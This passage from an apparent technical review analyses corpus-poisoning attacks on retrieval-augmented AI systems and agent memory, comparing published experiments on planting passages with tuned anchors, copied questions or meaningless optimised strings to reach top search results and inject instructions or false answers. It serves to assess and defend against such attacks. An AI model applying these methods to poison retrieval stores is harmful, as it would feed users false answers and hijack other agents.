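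An attack can fail completely if the attacker guesses wrong about the queries. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on poisoning the stored memories of AI agents, tested an attack whose designers had written its general-purpose query anchors for computer security. When the queries were factual questions based on Wikipedia, searches of a 1,000-entry store did not return the planted entries.

### Knowing a few of the words

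An attacker may know some of the words in a question, which is more than knowing its topic but less than knowing the full question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They gave the attacker two or four words drawn at random from each question, ignoring very short and very common words. For each question they planted five documents containing those words and an injected instruction, and checked whether any of the five reached the top ten. The attack needs no model weights and no optimisation.

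They used two small collections: SciFact, and the medical collection NFCorpus, with about 3,600 documents.

| Questions | Average usable words | Share known with 2 words | Exposure | Share known with 4 words | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 28% | 50.7% | 55% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long ones | 10.6 | 20% | 39.5% | 40% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 81% | 84.8% | 97% | 90.1% |

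Two known words are nearly always enough on NFCorpus, but its questions are so short that two words make up the whole usable question in 58% of cases, and four words do in 91%. The long SciFact questions, each with at least eight usable words, test partial knowledge more fairly. On those, knowing a fifth of the words got a planted document into the top ten about 40% of the time, and knowing two-fifths did so about 90% of the time.

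Those figures come from a hybrid search that combines BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that derives embeddings from the words that documents share. Half of the ranking therefore rewards matching words directly. Sung and colleagues also tested a modern neural retriever, BGE-small, but only with the complete question, where exposure was 99% to 100%. The effect of knowing only a few words remains unmeasured for a purely neural search.

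The attacker in this test also received words that the user had typed. An attacker who knows only the topic has to guess these words. For a question about a named drug or product, one or two words may be easy to guess, but a user can phrase the rest in many ways.

### Guessing the questions

A company's help pages often list what customers ask most, and forums show how people phrase it. An attacker could collect a sample of these questions or have a language model invent some. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave a language model the topic and three example questions, had it write about 250 more, and built the attack on those instead of on the real sample. This occasionally worked almost as well as using real questions, but the results depended heavily on the quality of the invented ones. They expect a diligent attacker could do better by making the questions more varied.

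In another of their tests, a language model wrote 150 questions that people might ask when buying a phone. The attacker used half of them to promote a fictitious brand in a store of more than eight million passages, to which the researchers had added 200 passages promoting real competitors. Ten planted passages reached the top ten for 76% of the other half, while ten plain copies of the advertisement reached it for none. This shows that a topic attack can work despite direct competition. It is weaker evidence about how well an attacker can guess queries, because the attack and test questions came from the same batch.

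Xu and colleagues describe MIRAGE, an attack that guesses queries by inventing questions that different imagined users might ask. It refines its planted text using feedback from the target system, though the attacker never sees the system's internals.

None of these experiments took a real help page and measured how many of users' later questions it covered. Such a page might well cover most questions for a public help desk with a few dozen standard ones, but perhaps very few for an internal research tool.

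### Attacks that use no questions

An attacker who doesn't know the questions can also use knowledge of the documents instead. Li and colleagues sorted a store's documents into groups and aimed one passage at the centre of each, reasoning that questions tend to lie near the documents that answer them. They justify assuming that the attacker knows the documents rather than the questions by noting that an outsider can type in questions and see what comes back, whereas privacy rules protect other users' questions.

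The attack was tested on FiQA and on ArguAna, a collection of about 8,700 arguments. When planted passages made up 0.01% of the store, or about six passages in FiQA and one in ArguAna, exposure at 20 exceeded 80% on both datasets for the two Contriever models. The attack had minimal effect on three other retrievers, even at poisoning rates up to 50 times higher.

ArguAna is an easy test for an attacker who doesn't know the queries, though, because its queries are arguments. They average 193 words, against 167 for the documents, so a sample of the documents is similar to a sample of the queries. FiQA provides stronger evidence because its queries average 11 words.

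Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* that assuming the attacker knows the questions is unrealistic and risks tuning an attack too closely to particular ones. In their main test, the attacker takes the document that ranks first for a hidden question and generates a nonsensical text with nearly the same embedding. Against SimLM, a strong dense retriever, these texts reached the top ten for 32% to 50% of questions across six question sets. Texts from an older method that swaps one word at a time, working from the same documents, did so for 45% to 77%.

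The attacker in this test never sees the question but does see its best answer, which reveals much of what the question is about. The planted text is nonsense with no message, because the aim is only to clutter the results. The paper's "attack success rate" counts a success whenever this text outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, so it can be much higher than exposure at 10. In one question set with an average of 95 relevant documents per question, the success rate was 98% while exposure at 10 was 43%.

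In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker can append text to any user's query, so there is no need to guess what users will ask. The planted passages only have to match a question the attacker has chosen. Appending text requires the ability to change queries before they reach the search, which is much stronger access than being able to add a document.

### From benchmark questions to real users

GASLITE's results are for an attacker who has the retriever's weights. This access is plausible for popular public models (Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of the small MiniLM model), but the results depend heavily on it. When Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas tested passages made for one retriever on another, exposure was 0% in most cases. GASLITE's passages transferred mainly between closely related models, such as the two Contriever models, and less well when they targeted a wide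 range of questions. A good sample of questions therefore has limited use for an attacker who optimises for the wrong model.

In most of these tests, the attacker's sample is also unrealistically good, because it comes from the same dataset as the test questions and so matches them in style, period and subject. A real attacker's sample could be out of date or skewed towards what people ask in public. MS MARCO's questions are real web searches, but people may question a company assistant differently. They may refer to an internal project by its code name, or follow up with "and for part-time staff?", which means little without the previous question.

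Exposure in these papers also weights every test question equally, whereas real users ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose a system receives 100 different questions, and ten of them make up half of its traffic. An attack that catches only those ten has an exposure of 10%, and one that catches only the other 90 has an exposure of 90%, yet each reaches half of all requests. Common questions are probably also the easiest to guess. Ben-Tov and Sharif noticed that the test questions most similar to the attacker's sample were mostly popular ones, such as the price of a particular iPhone. Benchmark figures could therefore understate the harm to a public service with repetitive traffic and overstate it for a private document store whose questions outsiders cannot predict.

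In Xu and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the attack papers study attacks on targets that the attacker does not know in advance, but only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers deal with such targets.

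## Experiments on embedding similarity

An attacker who knows the question still has to write text that scores higher for similarity to it than the clean passages do. Researchers have compared three methods: planting the message alone, adding a copy of the question, and adding an anchor that a computer search has tuned for similarity. A well-tuned anchor usually works. Copying the question takes no technical skill, and published exposure for this method ranges from about 20% to 100%.

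### One planted passage per question

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports the broadest comparison. The researchers used 11 datasets from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks, with corpora of a few thousand to 8.8 million documents. They drew 100 questions from each dataset and planted one passage per question. Each passage contained an instruction of about 60 words to give the same fixed answer whatever the question. The attack succeeded if the passage ranked in the top five by cosine similarity.

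The message alone never did so on any dataset. The researchers then used a search guided by similarity scores to find a short anchor to put in front of it. The table gives exposure at 5 for anchors of three lengths. The retriever was GTE ModernBERT, a small public model.

| Dataset | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact | 78% | 99% | 100% |
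| DBPedia | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| FiQA | 32% | 73% | 98% |
| SciDocs | 24% | 78% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| FEVER | 10% | 62% | 99.8% |
| MS MARCO | 8% | 35% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| ArguAna | 2% | 17% | 78% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.4% | 8% | 88% |
| Average | 28% | 63% | 94% |

Ten-token anchors (roughly seven or eight words) gave at least 97% exposure on eight of the 11 datasets. The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval across all 11 overstates the results on MS MARCO, ArguAna and TREC-COVID. Anchors of about 15 tokens usually brought exposure on MS MARCO and ArguAna above 80%. Exposure varies far more between datasets when the anchor is very short, and the researchers attribute such differences mainly to competition from clean passages.

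The anchor also worked with messages the researchers hadn't tuned it for. One anchor, placed in front of randomly chosen messages, raised their similarity to the question from as low as −0.1 to as high as 0.76. An attacker can therefore change the message without searching for a new anchor.

A repeat of the test on FiQA used eight embedding models, three of them commercial. Exposure was 100% on seven and 90% on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Finding an anchor cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question on the commercial models. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives little protection against an attacker who knows the exact question and can send texts to the same model.

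### When the message needs no anchor

The instruction in that experiment was unrelated to the questions, as were the toxic statements that Ben-Tov and Sharif planted in their test of exact questions. When planted alone, those statements also failed to reach the top ten on any of nine retrievers. A message on the same subject as the question can do much better.

In a further test, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* followed Zou and colleagues' set-up and used false answers to the target questions as the message. With Contriever as the retriever, a single false answer reached the top five on its own for 56% of questions in Natural Questions, 46% in MS MARCO and 100% in HotpotQA. Adding a copy of the question raised the figures for Natural Questions and MS MARCO to 99% and 97%, while HotpotQA stayed at 100%.

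Someone who wants to spread a false answer therefore needs less help from an anchor than someone who wants to inject an instruction. A store can also return a wrong document about half the time or more, even if nobody tuned the document for retrieval. The rates may be lower with other retrievers, because Contriever is unusually easy to attack.

The failure of the plain phone advertisements in Ben-Tov and Sharif's product test suggests that sharing a general subject with the question may not be enough for a passage to be retrieved. Those advertisements competed with passages about rival phones that often matched the question better, whereas a false answer addresses one question directly.

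### Why results for repeated questions conflict

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* calls simple methods such as repeating the question "largely ineffective". But in other experiments, including some in the same paper, repeating the question worked most of the time.

| Test | Passages per question | k | Message | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, ArguAna | 1 | 5 | Unrelated instruction | About 20% |
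| Ben-Tov and Sharif, MS MARCO, nine retrievers | 1 | 10 | Unrelated toxic statement | 31% to 96% |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, company emails | 1 | 5 | Several harmful instructions | 56% to 100% |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, three question sets, Contriever | 1 | 5 | False answer to the question | 97% to 100% |
| Sung and colleagues, SciFact and NFCorpus, BGE-small | 5 | 10 | Unrelated instruction | 99% to 100% |

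The figure for ArguAna is probably low because the anchors repeated only part of each query. The experiment compared anchors of up to 20 tokens, and ArguAna's queries average 193 words, so the longest anchor could hold at most about a tenth of a typical query. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that copy the whole query.

The larger number of passages in Sung and colleagues' test explains little. They varied the number of passages when testing their hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with an older kind of embedding. One passage gave 100% exposure on SciFact and 89% on NFCorpus, where five passages gave 91%. Passages that repeat the same question get similar scores, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

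The value of k matters more. On Contriever-MS, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages with repeated questions ranked first for 14% of questions and in the top ten for 59%. With k = 5, the figure would have been between the two. Their passages also faced more competition in MS MARCO than they would have in Sung and colleagues' two small collections.

The email experiment shows that the message matters too. The researchers planted messages in one employee's mail from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails are public, and had AI agents answer ten common questions about the mail. Copying the question gave 100% exposure for most of the instructions, but an instruction to spread a phishing message reached only 56% with GPT-4o as the agent and 63% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

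The average similarity to the question was 0.70 for the phishing message and between 0.73 and 0.78 for the others. A loss of a few hundredths thus accompanied a large loss of exposure. A tuned anchor raised the phishing message to 0.77, and its exposure to 100%. (The agents often reworded the questions before searching, and the rewording may have differed between tasks, so the message might not be the only cause.)

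Changing only the retriever can make a comparable difference. With the same corpus, messages and k, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that exposure ranged from 31% on ANCE to 96% on Contriever. No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so there is no general success rate for repeating the question. An operator should probably assume that the method works, since it requires no access to the embedding model and failed most often where competition was strong.

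### What the message does to the anchor

To see how much a message weakens the anchor, Sung and colleagues planted four kinds of passage:

- the question alone
- the question followed by an injected instruction
- the question followed by harmless filler of the same length
- the question followed by unrelated text from the same collection, cut to the same length

The experiments used nDCG@10, a score for ranking quality, to measure how much the planted passages harmed the ranking. The score is 1 when the relevant documents come in the best possible order, and a lower score means more harm.

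Adding the instruction made almost no difference with BM25, because the planted passages contained the question's words either way. It had more effect on embedding search, at least on NFCorpus, where the score with BGE-small fell from 0.345 to 0.137 when the planted passages contained the question alone and to 0.205 when they also contained the instruction. The instruction therefore weakened the attack, although at least one planted passage still reached the top ten for 98.8% of questions.

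On SciFact, the instruction barely changed BGE-small's score, which was 0.269 without it and 0.271 with it. SciFact questions average about 12 words and NFCorpus questions about three, so the same instruction outweighs an NFCorpus question more easily. This fits Xian and colleagues' suggestion that longer questions are easier targets for this kind of attack.

The unrelated text from the collection weakened the attack more than the instruction did. On NFCorpus, exposure was higher with the instruction than with the unrelated text, by 13.3 percentage points in a search that used only the older embeddings and by 3.4 points in the hybrid search. One possible reason is that ordinary medical text moves a passage towards another medical subject, while the older embeddings ignore words that aren't in the medical collection. Sung and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that the texts differed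 in topic and vocabulary. Their results show that an instruction's wording can affect retrieval, but not that retrievers respond to whether the instruction is malicious.

### How close is close enough

Ben-Tov and Sharif reported the average similarity of each kind of passage to its target question. The table covers the five retrievers that rank by cosine similarity. Exposure at 10 was 0% for the message alone and 100% for the message with their tuned anchor.

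| Retriever | Similarity, message alone | Similarity, question repeated | Exposure, question repeated | Similarity, tuned anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 59% | 0.97 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 57% | 0.96 |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 0.64 | 90% | 0.83 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.62 | 33% | 0.97 |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.96 |

An average similarity of 0.64 was enough for 90% exposure on the Arctic embedding model, while an average of 0.88 gave only 59% on E5. MiniLM and Arctic had nearly the same average similarity but very different exposure.

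No fixed similarity score separates success from failure across models, so it is more useful to compare a poisoned text's score with that of the best genuine answer. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) made this comparison for five retrievers on seven datasets, using 256 questions from each dataset. For each question, Gupta used a search guided by similarity scores to build a string of meaningless characters that excluded the question's own words. Gupta then compared the string's score with that of the highest-scoring passage that the dataset listed as relevant.

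The strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passages in 32 of the 35 combinations, and in 28 of them the median string ranked first in the whole corpus. On SciFact, for example, E5 gave the strings an average similarity of 0.90 and the best relevant passages 0.84. Random strings almost never beat a relevant passage, so the high scores came from the search. The three exceptions were all on ArguAna, which was also one of the hardest datasets in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

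These strings carry no message, so they aren't a complete attack, but they show that a meaningless passage can be closer to a question than any real answer. High similarity is therefore poor evidence that a passage is relevant when someone has had a reason to manipulate it.

Gupta also tried repeating the question's words with no message attached. On SciFact with E5, this scored higher than the best relevant passage for 97% of questions, compared with 98% for the tuned strings. Without a message, then, plain repetition can do about as well as tuning. A tuned anchor may help mainly by making up for the similarity lost when a message is added.

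### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

One cause is that the dot product, unlike cosine similarity, rewards long vectors. On Contriever, which uses the dot product, Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages averaged a score of 1.41 when they repeated the question and 3.45 when they included a tuned anchor. The tuned passages had much longer vectors than clean ones.

An attacker can lengthen vectors much more in some dot-product models than in others, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why. In the single-topic experiment, ANCE and mMPNet, which use the dot product, were less vulnerable than Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity. The two Contriever models account for much of the difference between the dot-product and cosine models.

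Another possible cause is anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that it correlates with vulnerability. If 768-dimensional embeddings pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated texts would usually be within a few hundredths of zero, but in E5 it is around 0.7.

In Gupta's control tests on SciFact, random strings had an average similarity to the questions of 0.742 in E5 and 0.575 in BGE-base. The best relevant passages averaged 0.838 and 0.802. An attacker starting from a random string therefore has less distance to cover in E5, the more crowded space. The string has to move about 9° closer to the question to match the best relevant passage, compared with about 18° in BGE-base.

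*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) gives this idea mixed support. Across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, crowding was strongly correlated with exposure to poisoned passages (r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the attack barely worked on four of the seven, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those four and the other three. The paper reports no such correlation on its two other datasets. It also found that training a model to spread its embeddings more evenly was not enough by itself to make the model robust.

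The same experiments suggest that some retrievers built on large language models are hard to attack. The attacker had the model's weights and a sample of questions, planted 50 passages, and aimed at unseen questions on many subjects. Exposure at 20 on Contriever ranged from 89% to 99.5% across three datasets. On Qwen3 it ranged from 0.3% to 11%, and on a GTE model built on a large language model it was zero. Larger Qwen3 models also seemed harder to attack, with exposure on HotpotQA falling from 25% on the smallest version to 11% on the largest.

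This seems to contradict *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, where the attack reached 100% on all three sizes of Qwen3. The results differ partly because that attacker had to match one known question rather than a broad range of unknown ones. The zero for GTE shows only that one search method found no text that worked; such text may still exist.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results give a reason to doubt that method. They tested an earlier attack that uses the same basic search, and on three of their nine retrievers it did worse than repeating the question, mainly because it tuned a sequence of tokens that changed when converted to text and back. An attacker has to submit text, so a good result on tokens may be of no use.

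Retrievers also differ in how much the position of the matching words matters. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested this by scattering an anchor's words at random through the passage. Exposure on FiQA stayed between 80% and 91% for five of the eight models, but was 68% for the smallest Qwen3, 22% for Contriever-MS and 6% for OpenAI's model. So in most of these models, similarity depends more on which words a passage contains than on where they are. The sensitivity of OpenAI's model is not a lasting defence, because an attacker can tune the anchor for its new position.

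A different design, ColBERTv2, may help more. It keeps separate embeddings for the words of a text and compares them individually, instead of using one embedding for the whole text. Gupta found that ColBERTv2 gave the relevant passages a higher average score than the meaningless strings on five of seven datasets.

### When the attacker tunes for the wrong model

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses can tune an anchor on another model and hope it still works. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested every pairing of its eight models on FiQA. The table summarises the results for each target model when the anchor was tuned on one of the other seven.

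| Target model | Average exposure at 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91% | 90% to 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 70% to 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 70% to 100% |
| Alibaba text-embedding-v4 | 81% | 60% to 100% |
| Voyage 3.5-lite | 50% | 30% to 60% |
| GTE ModernBERT | 46% | 40% to 60% |
| Contriever-MS | 34% | 20% to 40% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 20% | 0% to 30% |

The average over all 56 pairings is 61%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten test questions, so a single question may account for a difference of ten points. The paper's text mistakenly gives 10% for anchors tuned on Qwen3-0.6B and used against OpenAI's model, but the full results show 30% for that pairing and 10% for Qwen3-8B.

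The researchers point out that anchors transfer well within the Qwen family (the three Qwen3 models and Alibaba's text-embedding-v4), where the target model returned the planted passage 91% of the time on average. But these four models also returned it 81% of the time when the anchor came from outside the family, and anchors tuned on Qwen models averaged only 36% on the other four models. How easily the target model returns planted passages therefore seems to matter more than whether it is related to the model the anchor was tuned on.

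Other experiments found almost no transfer between models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports exposure below 1% for every pair of different models on all three datasets. Gupta's meaningless strings also worked mainly on the model they were built for, with some exceptions on NFCorpus.

The wording of the planted text may explain the difference. An attacker who knows the exact question can use an anchor that shares its words. One anchor printed in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* consists largely of words from the question or closely related words. Such words should bring a passage closer to the question in any competent embedding model. Gupta's strings contained none of the question's words, so they had to exploit peculiarities of a particular model. In the experiments that found less than 1% transfer, the attacker also didn't know the exact questions.

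If embedding similarity comes mostly from shared words, an attacker who doesn't know the model might do just as well by copying the question. The transfer test didn't include copied questions, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

### Combining knowledge of the questions and the model

Most tests of attackers who lack the embedding model's weights have assumed that the attacker knows the exact question. *TROPT* (2026), a text-optimisation framework, tested an attacker who knows only the topic. It planted ten passages in MS MARCO, aimed them at questions about Harry Potter, and used only the public interface of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The paper describes the result as, to its authors' knowledge, the strongest poisoning attack yet tested on a proprietary embedding model.

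There is less evidence about attackers who know the topic but not the model, and it is less alarming. Filling passages with sample questions on the topic failed on every retriever that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested except Contriever. An attacker who knows the exact question can copy it into a passage, which removes much of the need to know the model. The table lists these results, but the values of k and the numbers of passages differ, so small differences between cells mean little.

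| Embedding model | Attacker knows the exact question | Attacker knows only the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with weights | Ben-Tov and Sharif: 100% exposure at 10 on nine retrievers, with one passage | Ben-Tov and Sharif: 27% to 100% at 10 on nine retrievers, with ten passages |
| Known, through its interface only | *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*: 74% to 100% at 5 on 11 datasets, with one passage | *TROPT*: tested on one topic and one OpenAI model, with ten passages; strongest reported attack on a proprietary model |
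| Unknown, question copied | Ben-Tov and Sharif: 31% to 96% at 10, with one passage; Sung and colleagues: 99% to 100% at 10, with five | Ben-Tov and Sharif: sample questions failed except on Contriever |
| Unknown, anchor tuned on another model | *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*: 0% to 100% at 5, average 61%, with one passage | Ben-Tov and Sharif: worked mainly between closely related models |

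## Comparisons between small and large corpora

The most striking demonstrations of retrieval poisoning use stores so small that they hardly test retrieval, and comparisons between datasets usually change several things besides size. Both are therefore weak evidence that small stores are easier to poison, as warnings often suggest. The idea is still plausible, because a planted document in a small store competes with fewer others.

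### Demonstrations on very small stores

A widely discussed demonstration from 2026 used ChromaDB, an open-source vector database. Three fabricated documents led a language model to report false financial figures in 95% of runs, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. aminerj, who built the test, said in an online discussion that the store held only five genuine documents, so three of its eight documents were planted.

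The model received three documents, including the genuine one with the correct figure of $24.7 million, and still gave the planted figure of $8.3 million. This is evidence about how a small language model handles conflicting documents, but not about how hard it is to get a document retrieved. A search that picked three of the eight documents at random would return at least one planted document 82% of the time. One reader objected that adding three documents to a library of five to change a single answer was not an attack, but the system working as intended.

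Academic tests based on large datasets can also use very small document stores. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The full collections hold 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million documents, but for the main tests the researchers indexed only the documents that the datasets' labels link to the chosen questions. This left between 115 and 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. The researchers disclose this and warn against treating the results as measurements on the full collections.

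The 100 planted documents made up about 45% of the Natural Questions store. All five attacks in the comparison got a planted document into the top five for every question, but this was almost inevitable. The store had roughly one clean passage per question, so four of the five places had to go to planted documents or to passages about something else. In the tests of Lu and colleagues' own attack, planted documents took 47% of the top-five places. Only one document targeted each question, so more than half of the planted documents in the results had been written for other questions.

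On MS MARCO, exposure at 5 was lower, between 66% and 88% depending on the attack. The larger store might explain this, but MS MARCO also had about 90 labelled passages per question, while the other two datasets had one or two. The effects of these two differences can't be separated in this comparison.

### Why the poisoning rate misleads

The number of planted passages an attacker needs to dominate the results depends on k and on the clean passages that compete for the question, not on the total number of documents. Aminerj expected an attacker to need proportionally more planted documents in a mature collection. At three planted documents for every five genuine ones, an attack on MS MARCO would take more than five million. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a single planted passage with a ten-token anchor reached the top five for 74% of questions on that collection, although dominating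 the results takes more than one passage.

Sung and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how uninformative the poisoning rate is. In one condition, they planted five documents for a single question, measured the damage to that question's results, and removed the documents before moving on to the next question. In the other, they planted five documents for every question at once. The number of documents planted per question was the same in both conditions, but the poisoning rate was more than 200 times higher in the second.

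The table shows the results for their hybrid of keyword search and older embeddings. A higher nDCG@10 means a better ranking.

| Collection and condition | Planted documents in store | Poisoning rate | nDCG@10 | Planted documents in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, clean | 0 | 0% | 0.465 | 0 |
| SciFact, one question at a time | 5 | 0.10% | 0.183 | 5.0 |
| SciFact, all questions at once | 1,500 | 22.45% | 0.138 | 6.3 |
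| NFCorpus, clean | 0 | 0% | 0.267 | 0 |
| NFCorpus, one question at a time | 5 | 0.14% | 0.160 | 4.2 |
| NFCorpus, all questions at once | 1,615 | 30.77% | 0.138 | 6.2 |

On SciFact, the five documents aimed at the question caused 86% of the total damage, and the other 1,495 caused the rest. On NFCorpus, the first five caused 83%. An operator who dismissed a poisoning rate of 0.1% as negligible would have missed most of the harm to the targeted question. Sung and colleagues caution that the low rate describes concentrated poisoning by someone who knows the question, not random corruption of 0.1% of a store.

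The additional documents caused some harm, because documents aimed at one question can also be retrieved for similar ones. On SciFact, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% in the clean store to 55% with five planted documents and 41% with 1,500.

Planted documents can also displace each other in search results. When Sung and colleagues searched NFCorpus with the older embeddings alone, 82.4% of questions returned a document planted for them in the low-rate condition and 80.5% in the high-rate condition. But 96.6% of questions in the high-rate condition returned at least one planted document, regardless of which question it was planted for. Counting only the documents aimed at each question would miss part of this damage, but counting any planted document, as Lu and colleagues do, can make an attack seem better aimed than it is.

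Comparisons between papers also suggest that the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of an attack's success. In Lu and colleagues' MS MARCO test, about 1.1% of the store was poison and the attack had an exposure of 66%. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports 100% exposure on the full HotpotQA collection, where 100 planted passages would make up about 0.002% of the store. The two tests used different attacks and retrievers, and the poisoning rate doesn't reflect differences in how well an attack is targeted.

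### Eleven collections of different sizes

The main evidence against a size effect comes from *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, which used the same retriever and attack method on 11 full collections and reports no observable correlation between collection size and attack success. With ten-token anchors, for instance, exposure at 5 was 100% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million documents, and 78% on ArguAna, which has about 8,700.

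The paper wrongly lists NFCorpus at 36,000 documents and SciFact at 52,000, about ten times the 3,633 and 5,183 that Sung and colleagues give. Its figure of 87,000 for ArguAna is also ten times too high. With the correct sizes, the largest collection is about 2,400 times the size of the smallest, so the comparison covers a wider range than the paper implies. The order of the collections by size changes little.

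With the corrected sizes, the rank correlation between size and exposure is about −0.4 for anchors of three or five tokens and −0.3 for anchors of ten. (A value of −1 would mean that every larger collection was harder to attack than every smaller one.) Correlations this weak could easily arise by chance with only 11 collections. The data therefore neither establish a size effect nor rule out a moderate one, though the negative sign is consistent with the common claim that larger collections are harder to attack.

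The paper also describes MS MARCO and FEVER as being as vulnerable as small collections like NFCorpus. With ten-token anchors, this is true of FEVER, but exposure on MS MARCO was 26 percentage points lower than on NFCorpus. With three-token anchors, exposure was 94% on NFCorpus, 10% on FEVER and 8% on MS MARCO. Differences between collections are easiest to see when the attack is weak, because a strong attack succeeds almost everywhere. If a test finds 100% exposure in both a small collection and a large one, the attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference.

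*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* attributes the variation to the competition level, measured here as the score of the fifth-best clean document. On NFCorpus, where every ten-token attack succeeded, this score averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

The gap between NFCorpus and MS MARCO doesn't rule out an effect of corpus size. Even the simple tail model, which assumes that neither corpus contains anything relevant, predicts a gap about that large between corpora of 3,600 and 8.8 million passages. The gap within MS MARCO is better evidence. The attack succeeded on some questions and failed on others in the same corpus, so corpus size can't explain the difference. The questions differed in how closely the clean passages matched them.

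This is only an association, based on failures for about 25 of 100 questions. The researchers didn't add or remove competing passages for a given question, and questions with strong competition may differ in other ways, such as their length or how common their subject is.

Li, Lupart and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded more often on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, than on FiQA or Natural Questions. They speculate that this is because Touché-2020 has more relevant documents per question, which seems to contradict the competition account. But in the paper's main test, a planted text only had to rank above the lowest-ranked relevant document, which tends to be further down the list when a question has more relevant documents. If this experiment used the same measure, the higher success rate doesn't mean that planted text was more likely to reach a language model.

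Li, Lupart and colleagues also planted text in proportion to the size of each collection, which they considered the fair way to compare them. At a rate of 0.01%, the attacker gets about 270 passages in Natural Questions and six in FiQA. Comparing collections at equal rates therefore favours attacks on the larger one, unlike planting the same number of passages in each.

### Changing the size of one collection

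A cleaner test keeps the questions fixed and changes only the number of documents in the corpus. Qian (2026) ran this test on Wikipedia passages in *SilentRetrieval*. The attacker had the weights of the retriever, Contriever, and planted one document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions. Qian measured exposure at 10 and ASR, using a second language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

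| Clean passages | Poisoning rate | Exposure at 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Exposure fell by 12 percentage points as the store grew 210-fold, or about five points for each tenfold increase. But about three-quarters of the questions were still exposed when the store held 21 million passages, so an operator couldn't rely on growth alone for protection. The results for five million passages and above come from a sample of 1,500 questions and have a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the changes from one store size to the next are imprecise.

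The way Qian enlarged the store probably kept the effect small. The store of 361,000 passages already included about 109,000 from a dataset for training retrievers, which pairs each question with right answers and with "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but aren't. The larger stores kept all of these and added a sample of Wikipedia passages spread across its categories. Many of the strongest competitors were therefore already in the store of 361,000, and the added passages were mostly background. The fall might be steeper if a store grew by collecting more passages on the same questions.

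The attack also had an advantage that doesn't depend much on corpus size. It rewrites the clean passage that ranks first for the question, so the planted document starts out similar to the passage it has to outrank. An attacker who couldn't see the search results would have to write a similar document without that starting point, and their success might fall more as the corpus grew.

ASR fell by 18 points, more than exposure did. Qian suggests that genuine passages dilute the influence of a planted one even when the search returns it. Another possible reason is that the table counts exposure in the top ten, while the language model in Qian's standard set-up receives only five passages. A planted document that slipped from fourth place to eighth would still count as exposed but would no longer reach the model.

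Qian ran the same attack on the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, where exposure was 81.3%. This is slightly higher than in the Wikipedia stores of five million and ten million passages, although MS MARCO is between them in size. Changing the questions and the kind of text can thus offset a substantial difference in size. For the four older attacks that Qian reran, exposure was 4.5 to 5.2 points lower on MS MARCO than in the Natural Questions store of 361,000 passages. Qian calls this consistent with dilution in a larger corpus, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

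Lu and colleagues also varied the size of a single collection, building HotpotQA stores of 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Every store included the labelled documents for their 100 questions, and they filled the remaining places at random. Their attack's success rate varied less with size than that of CorruptRAG-AS, an older attack that presents the correct answer as outdated. The experiment holds coverage nearly constant, as a test of size should, but it was run only once, it measures the model's answers rather than exposure, and its largest store is only 2% of the full collection.

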